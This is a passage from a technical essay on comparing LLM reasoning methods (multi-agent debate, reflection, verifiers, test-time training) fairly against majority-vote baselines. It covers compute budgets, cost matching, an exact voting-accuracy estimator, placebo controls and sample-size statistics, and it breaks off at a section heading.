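A second useful comparison lets the model vote both before and after training. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training on majority answers raised the MATH-500 score by 23.7 points with one sample each, but by only 2.6 points (95% interval 0.5–4.7) when both models voted over 64 samples. Training on the true answers raised the scores by 26.2 and 9.9 points, respectively. So majority training mostly taught this model to give in one attempt an answer it could already have found by voting. The experiment used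 one model and a short run, and its result contrasts with TTRL's own on MATH-500, where the 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on the majority answers of debates between three copies of the same model, then tested them on separate questions. The best of their reinforcement-learning variants improved the single-sample score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.8 to 23.1 points. Another table gives the voted score of the untrained models' debates. The trained single-sample score was higher than this voted score in six combinations and lower in the other six.

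The table compares some of these results on the same basis. The first two rows come from TTRL and the rest from Samanta and colleagues, whose voted scores include the effect of the debate.

| Model and test | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, voted | Trained, one answer | Gain over one answer | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | about 37% | 40.2% | 27.3 | about 3 |
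| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 66.4% | 83.4% | 36.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9% | 32.8% | 46.0% | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0% | 49.6% | 45.1% | 22.1 | −4.5 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 2.8 | −7.0 |

The gain over one answer poorly predicts the gain over the vote. Llama-8B and Qwen-2B have nearly the same gain over one answer, but their gains over the vote differ by almost 18 points.

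A trained model that only matches the old vote can still be worth having, because after training it needs only one sample per question. But the compute this saves has to be weighed against the compute used in training. *SelectTTRL* (2026) points out that TTRL needs repeated sampling and updates for every test question, including those the model already answers reliably. With 64 samples per pass and 80 passes, as on AIME, training could take over 5,000 samples per question.

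The training also doesn't always work. When Samanta and colleagues trained on plain majority votes in the style of TTRL, Qwen-2B gained 24.5 points on GSM8K and Llama-3B lost 22.3. Unreliable labels are one possible cause. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the majority answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its vote count shrank. More sampling can fix labels that are wrong because the sample was too small, but not labels that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, a distinction made in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

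### Baselines that vote too much or too little

Unequal sample counts can also make a method look worse than its baseline. On GSM8K, Minerva's extra training data improved accuracy both with and without voting, but its single greedy answer scored 15.6 points below PaLM's 40-sample vote. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that the extra data did harm. If a method answers once, using about as much compute as one ordinary answer, comparing it with a heavily voted baseline hides its benefit.

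A self-consistency baseline with too few votes makes a method look better than it is. On the 70/30 benchmark, self-consistency scores 0.559 with three votes and about 0.66 with 41. A method that uses 41 samples to reach 0.62 scores 6 points above the three-vote baseline, but about 4 points below the 41-vote baseline, which uses the same number of samples.

A recent case shows how hard the choice can be. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-of-Thought*, have a model answer several related questions and then review all the answers together, so that it can spot contradictions between them. They call the system BoT-R. One baseline is ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the other is Reflection, which reviews each answer separately. They also tried voting over three samples of each baseline. These are the results for GPT-4o on Winogrande, a test of everyday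 reasoning with two options per question, and on GPQA:

| Method | Winogrande accuracy | GPQA accuracy | Winogrande cost | GPQA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.20% | 43.90% | $1.92 | $2.28 |
| ReAct, three votes | 86.98% | 41.39% | $5.71 | $6.75 |
| Reflection | 87.90% | 45.90% | $5.97 | $7.46 |
| Reflection, three votes | 88.86% | 46.65% | $23.52 | $34.21 |
| BoT-R | 89.00% | 48.80% | $3.51 | $5.17 |

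Voting lowered ReAct's score by 0.2 points on Winogrande (about 3 of 1,267 questions) and 2.5 points on GPQA (about 11 of 448). If this vote serves as $V$ in the identity, BoT-R gets credit for 7.4 points on GPQA, more than its 4.9-point lead over a single ReAct answer. The researchers attribute the drop to small votes amplifying sampling noise. But they ran the voted rows at temperature 0.7 and all the others at temperature 0, so the drop also includes any effect of the temperature change. Comparing the voted score with the average accuracy of the three separate ReAct samples would isolate the effect of the vote.

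The researchers say they used only three votes because of cost. Self-consistency often needs 10 to 40 samples for a reliable gain, they write, but three votes already made each baseline more expensive than BoT-R, and a larger vote would only widen the gap. This reasonably supports the claim that BoT-R is good value, since voted Reflection cost more than six times as much and still scored lower on both tests. The accuracy lead is less secure, at 0.14 points on Winogrande (about two questions) and 2.15 on GPQA. The GPQA figure also uses the better of two batch sizes. With the other, BoT-R scored 47.1%, which cuts the lead to under half a point. These results don't show how accurate either baseline would be with 10 or 40 votes.

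With an equal budget, though, voting helps ReAct little here. BoT-R's budget covers about two ReAct samples per question, and with ties broken at random, a vote over two samples is exactly as accurate as a single sample. A single ReAct answer is therefore close to the right baseline for an equal-budget comparison, and a three-sample vote would exceed the budget.

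## What should be held equal: samples, tokens, money or time?

The comparison of BoT-R with ReAct set the budget in money. A budget set in model calls or seconds might have allowed a different number of votes. Anyone who compares a method with a voted baseline has to choose a unit, and each unit leaves out some of the resources used.

| Budget | What it counts | Whom it favours | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
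| Samples | Independent complete answers | Methods that do extra work on each answer | Both systems do the same work per answer |
| Model calls | Every request to a model | Methods with long prompts or outputs | A service limits the number of requests |
| Generated tokens | All text the models write, including drafts and critiques | Methods that reread a lot | Same model on both sides, short prompts |
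| Input plus output tokens | All text read and written | One long answer, since every extra sample pays for the prompt again | Same model on both sides, much rereading |
| Price | Tokens weighted by a provider's rates | Methods that use cheap models or stored prompts | Someone pays for each query |
| Elapsed time | Seconds from question to answer | Methods that run in parallel | A user is waiting |
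| Tool or verifier calls | Searches, program runs, outside checks | Methods that generate a lot of text between tool calls | Answers depend on outside information |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes recording six of these quantities for every system as a "resource vector": thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and tool or verifier calls. (The number of model calls goes in a separate log.) For each quantity, the researcher states whether the two systems' amounts were equal, roughly equal, different but measured, or unreported. The six numbers stay separate because seconds and dollars cannot be added.

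### Samples leave out the cost of checking

Counting samples works when both systems only write answers, but not when one of them also checks its answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared plain voting with a verifier that reasons in writing before it judges a solution. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions, which makes it look efficient. But the checks cost something too. If a model writes $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

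$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Each check by the fine-tuned verifier used twice as much compute as a solution ($\lambda = 2$), so one solution with 32 checks used as much as 65 solutions without any. Even after the researchers varied the number of checks, Llama-3.1-8B with this verifier needed 8 times as much compute as plain voting to reach the same score on MATH. The verifier did better only at very large budgets. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the verifier beat voting's best score by 3.8%, using 128 times the compute.

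### Why nine calls can cost as much as 18 samples

Comparing methods by their number of model calls includes the calls used to check answers, but it counts a short call the same as a long one. This matters a lot for debates, where calls are longer because models read each other's answers.

Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, with $c$ tokens in the prompt and $\ell$ tokens in each answer. In the first round, each agent reads the prompt and answers it, just as in ordinary sampling. In every later round, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other $K-1$ agents. The debate therefore uses $KT(c+\ell) + K(K-1)(T-1)\ell$ tokens. One ordinary sample uses $c+\ell$, and dividing by this gives the number of samples that cost as much as the debate, which is Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula:

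$$k_{\text{tok}} = KT + K(K-1)(T-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary sample, or $\ell/(c+\ell)$.

In a debate with three agents, three rounds, a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, $r = 0.75$. One sample uses 400 tokens, and the first round uses 1,200. In each later round, every agent reads 700 tokens and writes 300, so the round uses 3,000. The total is 7,200 tokens, enough for 18 samples, although the debate makes only nine calls. Some debate studies give the baseline nine votes, which would use only half as many tokens.

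In some debates, the agents reread all messages from every earlier round, including their own. The cost in samples is then

$$KT + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2T(T-1)\,r$$

With the same numbers this comes to 29.25, so the baseline needs 30 samples to use at least as many tokens. The token count of this version grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Both formulas assume that agents pass on everything they write. If they share only a short conclusion, the debate uses fewer tokens, so it is better to count the actual tokens. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, five agents debated for three rounds, and their 15 calls used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 ordinary samples.

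### Reading and writing

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts only the tokens a model generates, because that count doesn't depend on how the model is served. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how much runs in parallel, and the cost of input depends on how a provider stores and batches prompts.

Counting only generated tokens favours methods that reread their own output, as Mirzaei acknowledges. One tested method draws eight samples, then has the model read them all and pick the best. This method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token it generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain voting. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, it scored 14.1 points below voting when both generated the same number of tokens, and 16.8 points below when input tokens also counted towards the budget.

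Which tokens are counted can change which method scores higher. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate scored 1.5 points below the voted baseline when all tokens counted and 0.2 points above it when only generated tokens counted. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so neither shows that one approach is better.

Token counts are also misleading when the two systems use models of different sizes. Singhi and colleagues estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2PT$ arithmetic operations to generate $T$ tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs ten times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter one to generate the same number of tokens. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a similar estimate, so a small verifier's tokens count for less than the generator's. Some of its verifiers have 19 million parameters,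 which would add about 0.3% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares voting with a verifier at equal numbers of output tokens, but warns that with different models this does not mean equal computation, time or money.

### Prompt caching separates price from tokens

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the price of a query as $\alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$, where $n_I$ and $n_O$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the provider's rates for them. When a user requests several outputs for one prompt in parallel, the paper counts the prompt once and every output separately. Prompt caching has a similar effect across separate calls, because the provider stores the results of processing a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with the same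 text.

Caching can change how many votes the baseline should get. An invented debate with three agents, two rounds, a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers uses 3,600 tokens, as many as 7.2 ordinary samples of 500 tokens each. If rereading the stored prompt is free and all other tokens have the same price, the bill for the debate covers 400 tokens of prompt, 600 of answers and 600 of other agents' messages, or 1,600 in total. The bill for voting covers the prompt once and 100 tokens per answer, so the same money buys 12 samples.

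For someone deciding which system to run, 12 is the relevant number, but it holds only at one provider's rates, which the provider can change. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends publishing the raw token counts next to any count that includes a caching discount.

### Running samples in parallel separates time from tokens

Samples in a vote do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using more computation on MATH-500 with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model. They compared a single, longer chain of thought with a vote over parallel samples. For about the same accuracy, the long chain needed one-ninth as many tokens, but the vote was 1.6 times faster.

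Extra samples can take little extra time when a chip serves only a few requests. Most of the time for each new token then goes into loading the model's parameters from memory, and one load can serve several samples at once. Going from one sample to 16 improved accuracy by nearly 10% and took almost no extra time. With 64 samples, accuracy improved only slightly more and the delay began to grow. A chip already busy with other users' requests has less spare capacity, so extra samples would slow it down sooner.

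*ThreadWeaver* (2025) approximates elapsed time by the number of tokens on the critical path, which is the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another. For a parallel vote, this is the length of the longest sample, however many samples there are. For a three-round debate, it includes at least three answers in a row. A time budget therefore favours voting over debate much more strongly than a token budget does.

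Time is the right thing to hold equal when a user is waiting, but the results may not carry over to other machines. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives no efficiency ratios because its strongest verifiers ran on outside servers under unknown conditions, so a ratio would have reflected the servers as well as the method.

### Tools

Equal token counts do not make a comparison fair if only one side has a tool such as a search engine or a set of software tests, because the tool can supply information that no number of votes will produce. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites the SMFR benchmark, where a system with specialised tools built by human experts scored 96.5% and voting with GPT-5 scored 57.0%. That gap may be due more to the tools than to cooperation between agents. Both sides should have the same tools. For example, if a method discards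 programs that fail a test, the baseline should apply the same test to its samples before voting.

### Which side may use more?

Exact equality is rarely possible, partly because samples come in whole numbers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that it is also unnecessary. A method deserves credit for a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource. A gain can be ruled out if a baseline scored at least as high as the method without using more of the resource.

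Suppose a debate costs as many tokens as 18 samples and scores 70%. These invented baselines lead to three different verdicts:

| Voted baseline | Its score | Verdict on the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 samples | 71% | No gain: a cheaper baseline did better |
| 18 samples | 68% | Gain over this baseline |
| 9 samples | 68% | Undetermined: more votes might have closed the gap |
| 24 samples | 71% | Undetermined: the baseline used more tokens |

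More votes can lower the baseline's score, as they did for GPT-3.5 on some multiple-choice tasks, even though the rule counts a larger budget as an advantage for the baseline. A researcher could therefore make a method look good by giving the baseline too many votes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi avoids this by comparing the method with the baseline's highest score at any number of samples within the budget.

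Under the rule, 356 of 516 multi-agent results from nine studies showed no gain, 51 showed a gain, and 109 were undetermined because the published comparisons lacked the necessary information. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems, so these shares may not be typical of the field.

### A common cap or each method's actual cost?

One way to set the budget is to give every method the same upper limit, such as the 20 queries or 10,000 tokens that Wang, Jain and colleagues allowed. This shows which method does best for someone who can use up to that amount, but it can be unfair to a method that stops early.

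Mirzaei instead measures how many tokens each method actually used and compares it with voting at the same token count. In Reflexion, for example, a model judges its own answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged its first answer correct every time, so it never tried again. It scored 74.0% with an average of 323 generated tokens, while a 16-sample vote scored 80.9% with 4,749. Under a cap of 16 samples, Reflexion would appear 6.9 points worse than voting. Compared at the number of tokens it actually used, which is close to that of one sample, it was 3.9 points better (95% interval −1.2 to 8.9). Neither difference measures whether reflection helps, since the model never reflected.

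When methods are matched on actual cost, a method's cost usually falls between the costs of two whole numbers of baseline samples, so Mirzaei draws a straight line between the neighbouring points on the baseline's accuracy-cost curve. The curve normally flattens as it rises, so the line lies slightly below it and gives the method a small advantage. Matching average cost also ignores how cost varies between questions. When it varies a lot, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests drawing baseline samples for each question until they have cost as much as the method did on that question.

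### When the model is the grader

The same problem arises when a model grades answers instead of writing them. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests graders on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which the grader has to find the first wrong step, if there is one. The solutions have 7.56 steps on average. A grader that checks each step in a separate call therefore makes about eight calls per solution, and its fair counterpart is a grader that reads the whole solution eight times and votes. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms:

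| Grader model | Whole solution, once | Whole solution, eight votes | Each step, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

Checking each step separately was better for all four models, but voting explains much of the apparent gain. For QwQ-32B-Preview, step-by-step checking appears 24.4 points better than a single reading, but voting alone accounts for 20.6 of those points. The match is approximate because checking one step may take more or fewer tokens than checking a whole solution.

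A step-by-step grader that also votes, checking each of $N$ steps $M$ times, makes $N \times M$ calls, or about 60 per solution with eight votes per step. This method scored 82.8 with the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Comparing that with the 77.8 from eight votes on the whole solution would repeat the original mistake, because the two methods make different numbers of calls.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) matches graders by input plus output tokens instead. It compares a vote over 1 to 64 judgements with a verifier that breaks a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and checks them. The tokens from all three stages count towards the verifier's budget. The verifier did at least as well as voting at every budget shown. The comparison may slightly favour the verifier, because each point on the curves shows the best setting within the budget and the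 verifier had more settings to choose from.

### Choosing before the results are in

No design can make all of these resources equal at once. If a vote gets as many tokens as a three-round debate, it can finish in about a third of the time. If it gets as much time, it can use far more tokens. With s1.1-32B on MATH-500, the long chain does better than the vote at equal tokens but worse at equal time, so a researcher who chose the budget after seeing the results could report either method as better.

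Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to name the resources they will match before they see any scores. They should still record the other resources, and mark any they did not measure as missing rather than zero. Work done before the test should be matched too. If researchers used tokens to search for the best arrangement of agents, the baseline should get as many tokens for tuning its prompt and sampling settings.

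## Which experimental designs separate a method from its vote?

The budget determines how many votes the baseline may use, but researchers still have to decide which runs to compare. They use five designs, and the right one depends on where voting happens in the method.

### Run both systems with and without the vote

The most direct design gives the plain model and the method one sample each, and then $k$ votes each. These are invented scores for $k=8$:

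| | One sample | Eight votes | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Method | 64% | 71% | 7 points |
| Gain from the method | 4 points | 1 point | |

The full table shows that the method adds 4 points to a single answer and only 1 point to a vote, so it mostly helps the model find in one try an answer that voting would have found anyway. Comparing the method's vote with the plain model's single sample would give an 11-point gain, because that comparison also includes the gain from voting.

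The one-sample scores should be averages over the same eight outputs used in the vote. If the researcher uses a greedy answer instead, the comparison mixes the effect of voting with the effect of temperature. Mirzaei measured the temperature effect for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, where one greedy answer scored 5.7 points higher than one sample at temperature 0.7 (95% interval 0.5 to 11.0). Plan-and-Solve, which has the model write a plan before it solves the problem, also ran at temperature 0 and scored 4.9 points above the sampled answer. The greedy answer without a plan scored slightly higher than Plan-and-Solve, so the 4.9-point gain is not evidence that planning helped.

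If one answer from the method uses as many tokens as two plain answers, researchers should compare a vote over eight of the method's answers with a vote over 16 plain answers. A method with a built-in vote has no single-sample score until the researcher removes the vote, for example by scoring each candidate answer separately.

The two columns also differ in how much they change from run to run. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) compares a new training method with a 64-sample vote by the untrained model, and warns that the voted score varies less across repeats for reasons unrelated to the method's stability. On a two-answer question with $p=0.6$, the variance of the outcome is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for one sample and about 0.09 for a 41-sample vote. The vote's result changes less between reruns, but its score wouldn't necessarily change less on a different set of questions.

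### Keep the samples and change the last step

Some methods sample several answers and then choose one by a rule other than voting. A researcher can apply that rule and a vote to the same stored answers, so that the prompt, the temperature and the random variation in sampling are identical. Mirzaei did this with eight samples per question, comparing the model's judgment of the samples with a vote counted by a program. Voting scored higher in all six combinations of model and test, by 1.3 to 17.3 points.

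Only questions on which the judge's choice differs from the most common answer can affect the comparison. Qwen2.5-7B's choice differed on 8 of 150 GSM8K questions. A result near zero may therefore mean that the judge nearly always agreed with the count, and it doesn't show that the judge chooses well when it disagrees.

The judge also needs a ninth call to reread all eight solutions. Losing to the vote despite this extra compute would be stronger evidence against the judge. If the judge wins, researchers should test the vote with more samples before crediting the judge for the improvement.

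A bad result may also come from how the researcher asked for the judgement. Mirzaei's smallest model picked the first candidate about three-quarters of the time, which is a position bias. A judge that scored each candidate separately might do better.

### Vote over the first round

In debate and other multi-round methods, the first-round answers are usually independent samples, so a vote over them provides a baseline without new model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this baseline as the minimum for researchers with little computing power. Comparing it with the method's final score isolates the effect of the later rounds. Both scores start from the same answers, so a lucky first round helps both.

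This baseline always uses fewer tokens than the full method, so comparing the two can rule out a gain but can't establish one. For example, the three-agent, three-round debate in the previous section used as many tokens as 18 samples, but its first-round vote has only three samples. If the debate scores higher than that vote, a larger vote might still match it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate logs, stopping after the first round would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

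The design fails if the first-round answers are worse than the plain model's, because the first-round vote is then too weak a baseline. This may happen when agents have to play a role or keep their answers short for the others to read. The vote also has to use the same counting rule as the debate. If the debate breaks ties by the agents' stated confidence, for example, the first-round vote should do the same.

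### Draw the baseline's whole curve

The first-round vote gives the baseline's accuracy at one cost, but the method may have a very different cost. Mirzaei's solution is to measure the baseline at many costs using one pool of samples:

1. Draw 16 independent answers to each question and record the tokens each one used.
2. Pick $k$ of the 16 at random, take their vote, and record whether it is right and how many tokens those $k$ answers used.
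3. Repeat step 2 200 times and average the results. This gives one point on the accuracy-cost curve.
4. Do the same for $k=1$, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16.
5. Measure the method's own average cost and read off the baseline's accuracy at that cost.

In step 2, each sampled answer may be used only once per vote, because a reused answer would always match itself and make the samples look more consistent than they are.

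If the method's cost $c$ falls between two points with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the straight line between them gives

$$a(c) = a_1 + \frac{c-c_1}{c_2-c_1}\,(a_2-a_1)$$

Suppose voting over 8 samples uses 2,400 tokens and scores 79.0%, and voting over 12 samples uses 3,600 tokens and scores 80.2%. For a method that uses 2,700 tokens, the matching baseline score by linear interpolation is $79.0 + \frac{300}{1200} \times 1.2 = 79.3\%$.

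The pool of samples can turn out to be too small to match the method's compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 samples per question for a debate that used as much compute as 22, so the curve ended before it reached the debate's level. With eight more samples per question, the debate's deficit grew from 1.5 to 2.6 points, though neither difference was statistically significant. A pilot run of the method would have shown how many samples to draw.

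When a voted baseline gets worse with more samples, a method's lead over it can depend on how the researcher fits the baseline's curve. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a puzzle in which each agent saw only part of the evidence. The voted baseline fell from 14.1% with one sample to 7.8% with five, and the debate scored 18.2%. The planned analysis fitted a curve that could not fall, which averaged the high and low points to 10.9% and gave the debate a statistically significant lead of 7.3 points. Using the baseline's best score at any $k$ within the budget instead cut the lead to 3.5 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

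A limit on answer length can also distort the comparison. Mirzaei capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and on MATH-500 the methods that generate one answer lost at least 10% of their answers to the cap. Methods that vote over several answers lost under 1%, since only some of the samples have to finish. Part of voting's advantage may therefore come from losing fewer answers to the limit. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had answered, the estimated differences between methods changed by up to 5.2 points, although this also removed many of the longest and hardest problems.

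### Plurality-U: an exact average over all votes

Picking subsets at random adds some error. Rerunning Mirzaei's analysis with a different random seed changed the estimated differences by up to 0.36 points. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses 500 random draws from a pool of 128 answers per question, and calls an exact calculation computationally prohibitive.

It would be, if a program had to go through the subsets one by one. A pool of 64 answers has more than $10^{15}$ subsets of size 17. But the result of a vote depends only on how many times each answer occurs, and Gui and colleagues use this to compute the exact average, which they call Plurality-U. For a pool of $n$ answers it is

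$$U_{n,k} = \binom{n}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S|=k} h(S)$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ of size $k$. The credit $h(S)$ is 1 if the correct answer wins outright, $1/(t+1)$ if it ties for first place with $t$ wrong answers, and 0 if it loses.

Take a pool of five answers, 25, 25, 40, 40 and 35, where 25 is correct, and let three of them vote. There are ten possible subsets:

| Votes for 25 | Other votes | Number of subsets | Credit for each | Total credit |
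|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any one wrong answer | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | one 40 and the 35 | 4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | both 40s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | both 40s and the 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total credit is $4\frac{1}{3}$, so Plurality-U is $4\frac{1}{3} / 10 = 0.433$. The average accuracy of the five answers is 0.4, so a three-sample vote adds 3.3 points on this question.

For larger pools, the algorithm gets the "number of subsets" column without listing the subsets. It first fixes the number of correct votes, $r$. Then it goes through the wrong answers one at a time and keeps a running count of the ways to have picked $s$ wrong votes so far, with no wrong answer above $r$ votes and exactly $t$ of them level with $r$. Here is the calculation for $r=1$ in the example, which needs two wrong votes:

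1. There are two ways to pick the one correct vote, since the pool contains 25 twice.
2. The algorithm comes to the answer 40, which the pool also contains twice. There is one way to pick no 40 and two ways to pick one. Picking both would put 40 ahead of the correct answer, so the algorithm leaves that case out.
3. It comes to the answer 35, which occurs once. The only way to reach two wrong votes is to add the 35 to one of the 40s, which gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ ways. Both wrong answers are now level with the correct one, so $t=2$.
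4. Multiplying by the two ways from step 1 gives four subsets, each worth $1/(2+1) = 1/3$.

For $r=2$, there is one way to pick both correct votes and three ways to pick one wrong vote, which gives three subsets worth 1 each. Adding up the credit and dividing by ten gives 0.433 again.

If the samples are independent and come from the same model with the same settings, Plurality-U is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a fresh vote. Any particular $k$ answers from the pool are then just as good as $k$ new ones, so the expected credit of each subset equals the accuracy of a new $k$-sample vote. The average of many quantities with the same expected value has that expected value too. The subsets share answers, but this affects only how much the estimate varies, not its expected value. (If the provider changed the model halfway through sampling, the argument would no longer hold.)

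Gui and colleagues compared the exact method with random subsampling on pools of 64 answers. Estimates from 2,000 random subsets were typically off by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and the exact method was still faster in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was a mathematics pool with a median of 22 different answers per question, where the exact method had many more cases to track.

The main practical benefit of the exact method is that two people with the same pool and the same rules get the same number. It does not reduce the luck involved in drawing the pool, which matters most when $k$ is close to the pool size. At $k=16$, a pool of 16 contains only one subset of that size, so each question contributes the outcome of a single vote. The pool should therefore be much larger than the largest $k$ of interest.

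### Replace the content with a placebo

If a debate improves the agents' answers, the improvement could come from what their messages contain, or just from getting a longer prompt and another chance to answer. A placebo run keeps the agents, the rounds and the final vote but replaces the messages with irrelevant text. Since both runs vote the same way, a difference between them can't come from the vote.

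Good placebo text is hard to write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each message with an answer to a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's character count. On the split-evidence puzzle, the placebo run still used 48% more tokens than the real debate, partly because the agents wrote longer replies. The placebo text was also somewhat relevant, since the same four candidate names appeared in every puzzle.

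Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also used reasoning from unrelated problems as a control. They note that this text may still help, for example by showing a useful piece of arithmetic or the right answer format. In a second control, agents revised their own answers with the same kind of prompt but saw no messages, so any difference from the debate would come from the messages rather than the prompt's format. On a hard version of GSM8K, debate among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8%, compared with 25.6% for a single answer, but both controls scored higher than the debate.

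A placebo made of meaningless filler gives the model no useful content. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) repeats one sentence about a moderator noting the time until it has as many tokens as the argument it replaces. However, this repetition looks nothing like a real message and may itself distract the model. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested filler and irrelevant passages on a single model and found that they changed accuracy by at most 6 points, apart from one drop of 19 points. Even 6 points is more than many methods claim to gain, so a method can look better than its placebo just because the placebo lowered accuracy.

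Suppose plain voting scores 60%, a placebo debate with irrelevant messages scores 52%, and the real debate scores 57%. The real messages raise the score by 5 points over the placebo, but the debate still scores 3 points below plain voting. A method therefore has to beat both the placebo and plain voting.

A finer version of the design removes one part of the message at a time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares the full message with only its final answer, only its reasoning, and no message at all, and finds that the reasoning accounts for most of the influence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares bare opinions, generic text and plausible wrong reasoning, but notes that these also differ in length and style. Both studies measure what makes a model change its answer, not what makes it more accurate.

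### How many questions does a comparison need?

All five designs compare two scores, and on a small test the difference between them may be luck. Suppose the baseline gets 105 of 150 questions right (70%) and the method gets 111 right (74%). The method alone is right on 12 questions, the baseline alone on 6, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 132.

The 132 questions don't favour either system, so the evidence comes from the other 18, which split 12 to 6. The standard error of the difference, or the typical size of its chance variation, is 2.8 points, so the 95% interval for the 4-point gain runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. McNemar's test, which Bertalanič and Fortuna use, counts only the questions where the two systems differ. Here it gives $p=0.24$, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time if the two systems were equally good. Without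 pairing the results by question, the standard error would be 5.2 points.

When the baseline is a point on a curve, a bootstrap can produce the confidence interval for the difference between method and baseline. Mirzaei draws 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. Each drawn question keeps both systems' results, which preserves the pairing. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

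Mirzaei's standard errors at 150 questions ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with a median of 2.6. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, or 5.1 points at the median. But if the true difference is exactly 5.1 points, chance will push the measured one below that line half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.3 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, which gives these rough figures for other tests:

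| Test | Questions | Standard error | True difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 5.8 points | 16 points |
| Mirzaei's samples | 150 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.3 points | 6.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |

The table assumes that results vary from question to question as much on every test as they do in Mirzaei's median comparison. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 2,000 questions. If a 150-question test shows no significant difference, there could still be a real gain or loss of several points.

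Running the same questions again doesn't replace having more of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran 100 questions three times and report one score as 60.7% ± 5.5 points, the margin that 300 separate questions would give. For a claim about new questions, the margin could be as wide as 9.6 points if the three runs mostly agreed with each other. Mirzaei's intervals account for the choice of questions but not the variation between runs, because Mirzaei ran each randomised method only once.

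Testing many methods also produces false alarms. If seven useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is about 30% when the tests are independent, and with 36 comparisons it is 84%. The Holm correction guards against this by sorting the $p$-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. With seven comparisons, the smallest must be below $0.05/7$, the next below $0.05/6$, and so on until one fails. The result depends on which comparisons the researcher counts together. Ten of Mirzaei's 36 differences were significant after correction within each combination of model and test, but only two were significant after correction across all 36.

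### Fix the settings before looking at the scores

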